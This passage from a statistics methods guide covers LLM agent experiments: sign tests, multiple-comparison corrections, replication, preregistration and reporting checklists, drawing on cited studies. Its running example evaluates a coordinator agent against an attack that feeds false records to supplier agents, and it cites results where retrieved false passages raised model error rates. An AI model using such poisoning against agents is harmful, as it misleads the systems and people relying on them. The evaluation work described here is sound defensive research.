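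Researchers also tend to choose models that are popular, cheap or able to do the task, rather than choosing at random. Mandujano Reyes chose models with similar accuracy so that their ranking wouldn't be obvious, which is sensible for testing a statistical method but gives a poor idea of how much models vary. No formula can correct for this kind of selection. The experimenter can at least choose models by a rule written down before the first run, such as taking the newest model from each of eight developers on a certain date. The average would then describe a population that readers can identify, even if it doesn't cover next year's models.

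### Five positive models out of five

Zheng and colleagues' extension to other language models is a good test of this reasoning. They first ran their main comparison on five more models, with three runs per arm in each scenario. The table gives the effect of conversation on personality drift, averaged over the two scenarios.

| Model | Effect of conversation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.094 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.125 |
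| Llama-4-Scout | +0.323 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +1.073 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +3.125 |

All five effects are positive. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, this would happen with probability (1/2)⁵ = 0.031, which Zheng and colleagues report as the p-value of a one-sided sign test. A one-sided test is defensible because results from the original model had already suggested the direction. The two-sided p-value is 0.0625, the lowest that a two-sided sign test can give with five models.

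The sign test uses only the direction of each effect, so an effect of 0.094 counts as much as one of 3.125. Averaging the effects gives 0.95, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 2.54. The interval is wide because the effect for Qwen3-VL-32B is about three times as large as the next largest. This model is also related to the original model, another Qwen, so it adds less independent support than a model from a different developer would. The DeepSeek result has the problem of the two model names described earlier, and its effect was slightly negative in one scenario. Without DeepSeek, the sign test's one-sided p-value is 0.0625, and without Qwen3-VL-32B as well, it is 0.125.

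The later runs covered GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-4-Scout again, along with three new models, and all the effects were again positive. Counting each model once, the effect was positive in eight out of eight models (one-sided p = 0.004). But one of the new models is another DeepSeek model, and GLM-4.7-Flash answered the questionnaire almost at random, so its positive result means very little. There is good evidence that conversation increases drift in several models from different developers. There is much weaker evidence about how large the effect would be in an untested model, since the estimates range from almost nothing to more than three points.

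### When one model shows an effect and another doesn't

To find out whether the coordinator's effect differs between models, the analyst has to compare the effects directly. In the three-model supplier example, the effect is significant for the second model (10 points, p = 0.046) but not for the third (3 points, p = 0.55). The difference between the two effects is 7 points, with a standard error of √(5² + 5²) = 7.1, which gives p = 0.32. The data are therefore quite compatible with equal effects, even though only one of the two original p-values is below 0.05.

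In Zheng and colleagues' later runs with Llama-4-Scout, conversation had a significant effect in Riverton (+1.125, p = 0.0008) but not in Greenfield (+0.533, p = 0.11). The intervals imply a p-value of roughly 0.07 for the difference between the two scenarios, so the scenario may not matter. But the effect in Riverton clearly differs between Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4.1-mini, for which it was 0.003 with an interval of −0.14 to 0.14. A narrow interval around zero, unlike a high p-value alone, is evidence that an effect is small.

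Zhan and colleagues' study of hedged and confident claims has a similar problem. They write that hedging has the strongest effect in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, but for Llama 3 the effect is only three extra errors. Even if all the discordant pairs went the same way, McNemar's exact test would give p = 0.25. Differences between models in the main attack are much easier to establish. When half the retrieved passages were false, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate rose from 8% to 36% and Qwen2.5's from 7% to 76%, with well over 100 claims per model.

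The direct way to test whether β₃ differs between language models is to add a term to the mixed model that lets it vary. A test of whether all three supplier effects are equal gives p = 0.054, so the evidence for a model-specific effect is borderline. A paper could fairly report that the benefit ranged from 3 to 20 points and that chance might explain much of the range.

### Many comparisons

An experiment with several models, attacks and outcomes has many chances of producing a false positive. Mandujano Reyes simulated 2,000 experiments with four equally good models and tested all six pairs for a difference at the 5% level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the experiments. The figure would have been 26% if the tests had been independent, but it was lower because pairs that share a model tend to give similar results.

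The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, and reduced the false alarms to 4%. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same guarantee. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In the real comparison of six models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did after either correction.

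For the three supplier models, the p-values are 0.00006, 0.046 and 0.55. Under Holm's method, the first is significant because it is below 0.05/3 = 0.017. The second is above 0.05/2 = 0.025, so the method stops there, and the coordinator has a significant effect with only one model. The estimated effect for the second model, 10 points, is still the best guess for a builder who uses that model, but the paper shouldn't present it as established.

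Corrections make real effects harder to detect, so it helps to limit the number of tests in advance. The supplier experiment has one main comparison, the difference between the two losses, which needs no correction if the analyst names it in the plan before the first run. The effects for individual models form a second group of tests, which the analyst corrects together. The analyst can report any other finding as exploratory, with the number of comparisons that produced it. The choice of statistical method also belongs in the plan, because it can change which differences count as significant. In Mandujano Reyes's results, the difference between two models passed the corrected threshold of 0.0033 in a paired test but narrowly missed it in the mixed-effects model (p = 0.0034).

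## Replicating the result

Suppose the coordinator reduces the loss by 15 points in the supplier experiment. The errors that a second experiment can reveal depend on which parts of the first it changes.

### What each repetition tests

| Repetition | What changes | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalyse the saved logs | Only the analysis | A mistake in the scoring or statistics |
| Rerun the same system | The random draws | A result due to chance |
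| Use a new model | The model in every arm | An effect peculiar to one model |
| Use new tasks | The purchasing scenarios | An effect peculiar to the first scenarios |
| Use a new attack | The attacker's method | Protection against only one kind of attack |
| Have another team build it | The code, prompts and people | A hidden fault or an undocumented choice |

A replication that changes the model, tasks and attack together is strong evidence if it succeeds, but if it fails, nobody can tell which change was responsible. A researcher who wants to explain failures should therefore change one thing at a time.

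Rerunning the same software also repeats its faults. In Otterson's first experiment, the software cut off Claude's long replies, which gave the GPT critic a false advantage. A rerun would probably have cut them off again, and the false result would have looked well replicated. Replies hit a limit three more times in the second experiment, but by then the software detected it. Another team writing its own software from the published description would be unlikely to introduce the same fault.

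A rerun on a hosted model is an exact replication only if the provider still offers the same model. The provider may have retired it, which makes the rerun impossible, or changed it under the same name, in which case the rerun tests a different model, perhaps without the replicator knowing. Either way, the replicator should run every arm again instead of comparing new results from one arm with old results from another.

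Downloaded weights preserve the model, although an identical reply may also require the original software and hardware. Archived transcripts preserve what the agents did, and Chen corrected the faulty τ-bench scores from saved tool calls. But transcripts don't show what the reviewer would have done with a different message. To partly check whether a hosted model has changed, the replicator can resend a few hundred archived prompts and compare the new answers with the old ones. A clear difference means something has changed, but similar answers are weaker evidence that nothing has, because the change might affect only other prompts.

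### Thirty runs of one forum

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, simulated 30 days of a technology forum 30 times, changing only the random seed between runs. They modelled the forum on a section of Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit. Each run began with 50 agents, and others joined and left every day. All the agents used an open model on the researchers' own hardware. They then compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum.

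The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a text is to be toxic. In a power-law network, a few users have very many contacts and most have hardly any.

| Measure | Simulated runs | Real periods |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 904 (46) | 733 (263) |
| Unique users | 610 (30) | 591 (170) |
| Active users per day | 37.3 (1.4) | 32.7 (9.8) |
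| Average toxicity | 0.143 (0.016) | 0.119 (0.020) |
| Contacts compatible with a power law | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

A single run could easily have misled the researchers. If the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen run would have fewer comments than a randomly chosen real period about 26% of the time, even though the simulation averages 171 more. It would be less toxic about 17% of the time, even though the simulation is more toxic on average. Five runs, or one in six, had a realistic distribution of contacts, so if the researchers had done only one run and it was one of these, they might have reported a match that the simulation usually fails to produce.

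A single run also can't show how much results vary. The number of comments varied nearly six times as much between real periods as between runs, perhaps because the real forum had news events and changes in membership that the simulation left out. Predictions of how busy a real month might be would therefore be far too confident if they were based on the 30 runs.

Tomašević and colleagues treat overlapping 99% confidence intervals as a sign of agreement, which is a lenient test. The number of active users per day passes this test, but the simulated average is 4.6 users higher, with a 95% interval for the difference of about 0.9 to 8.3, so the simulated forum is probably busier than the real one. The researchers do warn that the overlaps show only coarse agreement, because a difference had to be at least about 0.9 standard deviations for their design to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

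Thirty runs with the same settings can't show whether the result depends on those settings. In separate 10-day simulations, giving the agents neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47%, and making comments much more likely relative to posts more than doubled the number of comments per day. These figures may not apply to the main simulation, because average toxicity was more than three times as high in the 10-day baseline (0.459).

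### Auditing the design choices

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should test such choices systematically before drawing conclusions. Its main evidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two copies of a model played ten rounds per run, with 30 runs per condition. Every agent had a persona describing it as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table.

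Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and one for DeepSeek-V3.2. An experimenter who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format didn't matter. Changing how the agents saw their past moves had much less effect on GPT-5.2, usually under ten points.

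*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, compares these games with games against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates. Switching from the paragraph to the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the programs, compared with 75 when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Playing another agent instead of a program also made the effect larger for Claude and Gemini but smaller for DeepSeek. Testing a prompt on one agent is therefore a poor way to predict how sensitive a team will be to its format.

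The audit that Ye and colleagues propose has five steps:

1. State the claim and what would have to stay true for it to survive.
2. List the choices that could affect it, and decide which ones are part of the claim.
3. Before seeing results, write down the alternatives, models, number of runs and criteria for survival.
4. Report how much each change altered the result, with its uncertainty.
5. Classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

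The second step affects how to interpret a change in the result. If the coordinator helps with three suppliers but not with thirty, the claim needs a narrower scope. If it helps when the prompt uses paragraphs but not when it uses bullet points, the result probably reflects the prompt more than the coordinator. (Ye and colleagues limit their proposal to simulations of human behaviour, but the supplier team's prompts carry the same risk.)

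Running the supplier experiment with three prompt formats on each of four models would take 12 × 932 = 11,184 runs. Ye and colleagues argue that not every study needs such a large audit, because the audit should match the strength of the claim. An exploratory study needs only modest checks, a claim about mechanism needs more, and advice on policy needs the most. They also recommend starting with the choices most likely to affect the claim and listing the ones left untested.

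This is a reasonable answer, but it leaves researchers to guess which choices matter, and few would have guessed that bullet points did. The experimenter could instead vary the format within the original 932 runs, randomly assigning one of three formats to each scenario and using it in all four arms. The average would then cover all three formats. With about 78 scenarios per format, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two formats only if the coordinator's benefit changed by about 37 points, so it would probably miss a moderate difference.

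### When two explanations predict the same result

Repeating an experiment can't settle a dispute if both sides expect the same outcome. In 2025, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in *Science Advances* that populations of agents playing the naming game spontaneously settle on a shared word, and that a committed minority that always uses a different word can overturn the convention.

In *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the models are reproducing conventions they met in training. They report that models recognise the structure of the game despite the original study's precautions. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) accept that contamination is an important concern and may hinder some experiments, but deny that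 it rules out studying behaviour that truly emerges in a population.

Recognising a game makes recall possible, but it doesn't prove that recall causes the agreement. In a later study of group size by Flint and colleagues, individual Llama agents preferred one word, but larger groups tended to settle on the other. This is hard to explain if agents simply remember which word should win. But they might have learned a general routine in training, such as repeating their last partner's choice, and would still need to interact to reach agreement.

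A new experiment could separate these accounts with two invented words and three arms. In the first arm, agents play live partners and gain points for matching. In the second, they gain points for matching prepared replies, in which one word becomes dominant for half the agents and the other word for the rest. In the third, agents play live partners but gain points for choosing different words.

| Arm | Agents recall a winning word | Agents recall a copying routine | Agents respond to the points |
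|---|---|---|---|
| Live partners, points for matching | One shared word | One shared word | One shared word |
| Prepared replies, points for matching | One shared word | About half use each word | About half use each word |
| Live partners, points for differing | One shared word | One shared word | No shared word |

Only the second and third arms can distinguish the explanations, so rerunning the first more times wouldn't help. To test the claim about minorities, the experimenter could add committed agents to the first arm and increase their number. If the other agents are recalling a winning word, they shouldn't switch.

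A model might also have read about games that reward players for differing, so a stronger test would control the training, which requires a model with a public training set. *Soft contamination* describes a search of the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for passages equivalent in meaning to benchmark questions. The search found matches for 76% of one set of coding problems and all of another. The paper notes that the usual filters, which match sequences of words, miss such passages. A similar search could find descriptions of the naming game.

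The experimenter could then train copies of a model on increasing amounts of such text. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) used this design for a different task, finding security flaws in code. Adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised the score (maximum 1) by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost in proportion to the amount added. If agents trained on more text about the game agree faster or yield to smaller minorities, recall contributes to the result.

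*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) suggests another control, training every model on the same task data before comparing them. Most apparent cases of emergence in that study disappeared after this adjustment. In the naming game, the same training would reduce differences between models that come from unequal exposure, but it couldn't show how a model with no exposure would behave.

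Data leakage also affects studies of attacks. *Chasing Shadows* found it in 57% of the papers on language models and security that it reviewed. A supplier team may resist a published attack because the attack was in its model's training data, so the experimenter should write new false records and keep them private until the runs are over.

### Registering the plan

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. It lets readers check that the researchers didn't choose their main result afterwards. For the supplier experiment, the plan should fix:

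- the main comparison, its scale and its statistical test
- the models, prompts, scenarios and attack
- the number of runs and when to stop
- the rules for scoring and for failed runs
- the results that would count against the claim

The pilot comes before registration, because its purpose is to change the plan. In the registered plan, the researchers should state what they found in the pilot and what they changed as a result. Otterson's first plan allowed the pilot runs to count as data, but he later had to discard and repeat them because of a software fault.

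Like Shao and colleagues, Otterson used software to enforce the plan. He also logged all 11 later amendments to it. For the second experiment, he published the protocol in a public code repository before writing the software to run it. A repository is less independent than a registration service but still leaves a dated record.

Exploratory findings belong under a separate heading, and new runs can then test them properly. A plan can also mark a comparison as tentative in advance. Otterson marked the second comparison of the two critics this way and drew no conclusion from it because four programs were too few.

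Preregistration doesn't protect against a faulty instrument. Under Otterson's plan, the GPT critic would count as better if the p-value was below 0.05 and the difference was in its favour. The cut-off replies produced a false result that met both conditions. A review of the finished analysis caught that fault, and a later review of the manuscript found that the arms had started from different tests. Researchers should ask outsiders to check the logs and design as well as the plan.

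### What to report

Each item in this checklist gives readers a way to find a particular error.

| Report | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and all four success rates | Better performance under attack presented as greater robustness |
| The unit of analysis, with the number of runs and scenarios | Dependent observations counted as independent |
| Every agent's model version, role, tools and budget | Teams that differ in more than the design under test |
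| Full prompts and code, including versions tried and dropped | A result that depends on wording |
| The attacker's knowledge, attempts and instructions | Arms that faced different attacks |
| The share of runs in which the attack reached its target | A failed attack mistaken for a strong defence |
| The date and order of every run | A model that changed between arms |
| Every run started, and why it ended | Failed runs dropped from one arm |
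| The scoring code, and the judge's error rates in each arm | A difference created by the scorer |
| The dated plan, pilot results and all later changes | An analysis chosen after seeing the data |
| Every comparison made, with its estimate and interval | A chance finding picked from many |
| Results for each model and type of scenario | An average that hides opposite effects |

Publishing the transcripts lets others check many of these items directly. If the transcripts contain working attacks or private data, the researchers can share them with reviewers on request.

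### Judging whether a replication agrees

Comparing statistical significance is a poor way to judge a replication, but people often call one successful if both results are significant and a failure if only one is. Suppose the coordinator really helps and two teams each have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Both will get a significant result 64% of the time, and exactly one will do so 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. People using this test would therefore see a contradiction about a third of the time, even though none exists.

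As when comparing effects between models, it is better to calculate an interval for the difference between the two estimates. Suppose the original supplier experiment gave an estimate of 15 points, with an interval of 6 to 24, and two other teams repeat it:

| Replication | Scenarios | Estimate (95% interval) | Significant? | Original minus replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 12 points (−6 to 30) | No | 3 points (−17 to 23) |
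| Large | 1,500 | 4 points (0.4 to 7.6) | Yes | 11 points (1 to 21) |

The small replication isn't significant, but its estimate is close to the original. An average of the two, weighted by precision, is about 14 points, with an interval of 6 to 23. The small study adds little information, and the interval for the difference between the two estimates is so wide that the study had little chance of detecting a disagreement. The large replication is significant and has the same sign as the original, but its estimate conflicts with the original's. If a builder needs a benefit of at least ten points to justify installing a coordinator, the large study is good evidence against installing one.

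A replication's estimate doesn't have to fall inside the original 95% confidence interval. Even if the true effect is identical and both experiments are the same size, it will fall outside about 17% of the time.

For example, the two papers by Ye and colleagues both simulate 100 agents discussing the regulation of AI on a social network. Both measure how strongly agents favour others who share their opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the first paper, GPT-5.2 agents that saw ten posts instead of five scored 0.030 higher (p = 0.014). In the second, the number of posts changed the score by only 0.001, which wasn't significant.

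The first p-value implies a standard error of roughly 0.012. The two estimates differ by about 0.03, and if the second was about as precise as the first, the interval for that difference runs from just below zero to 0.06. The results are therefore only just compatible. Changes to the settings or to the hosted model could also have contributed to the difference.

The papers also differ on the effect of how often agents are active. The second found that this changed the score by 0.068 (p < 0.001), while the first found no significant effect. These results are harder to compare because the first paper shows its result in a chart but doesn't give the effect size in the text, so the two estimates might be close together or far apart.
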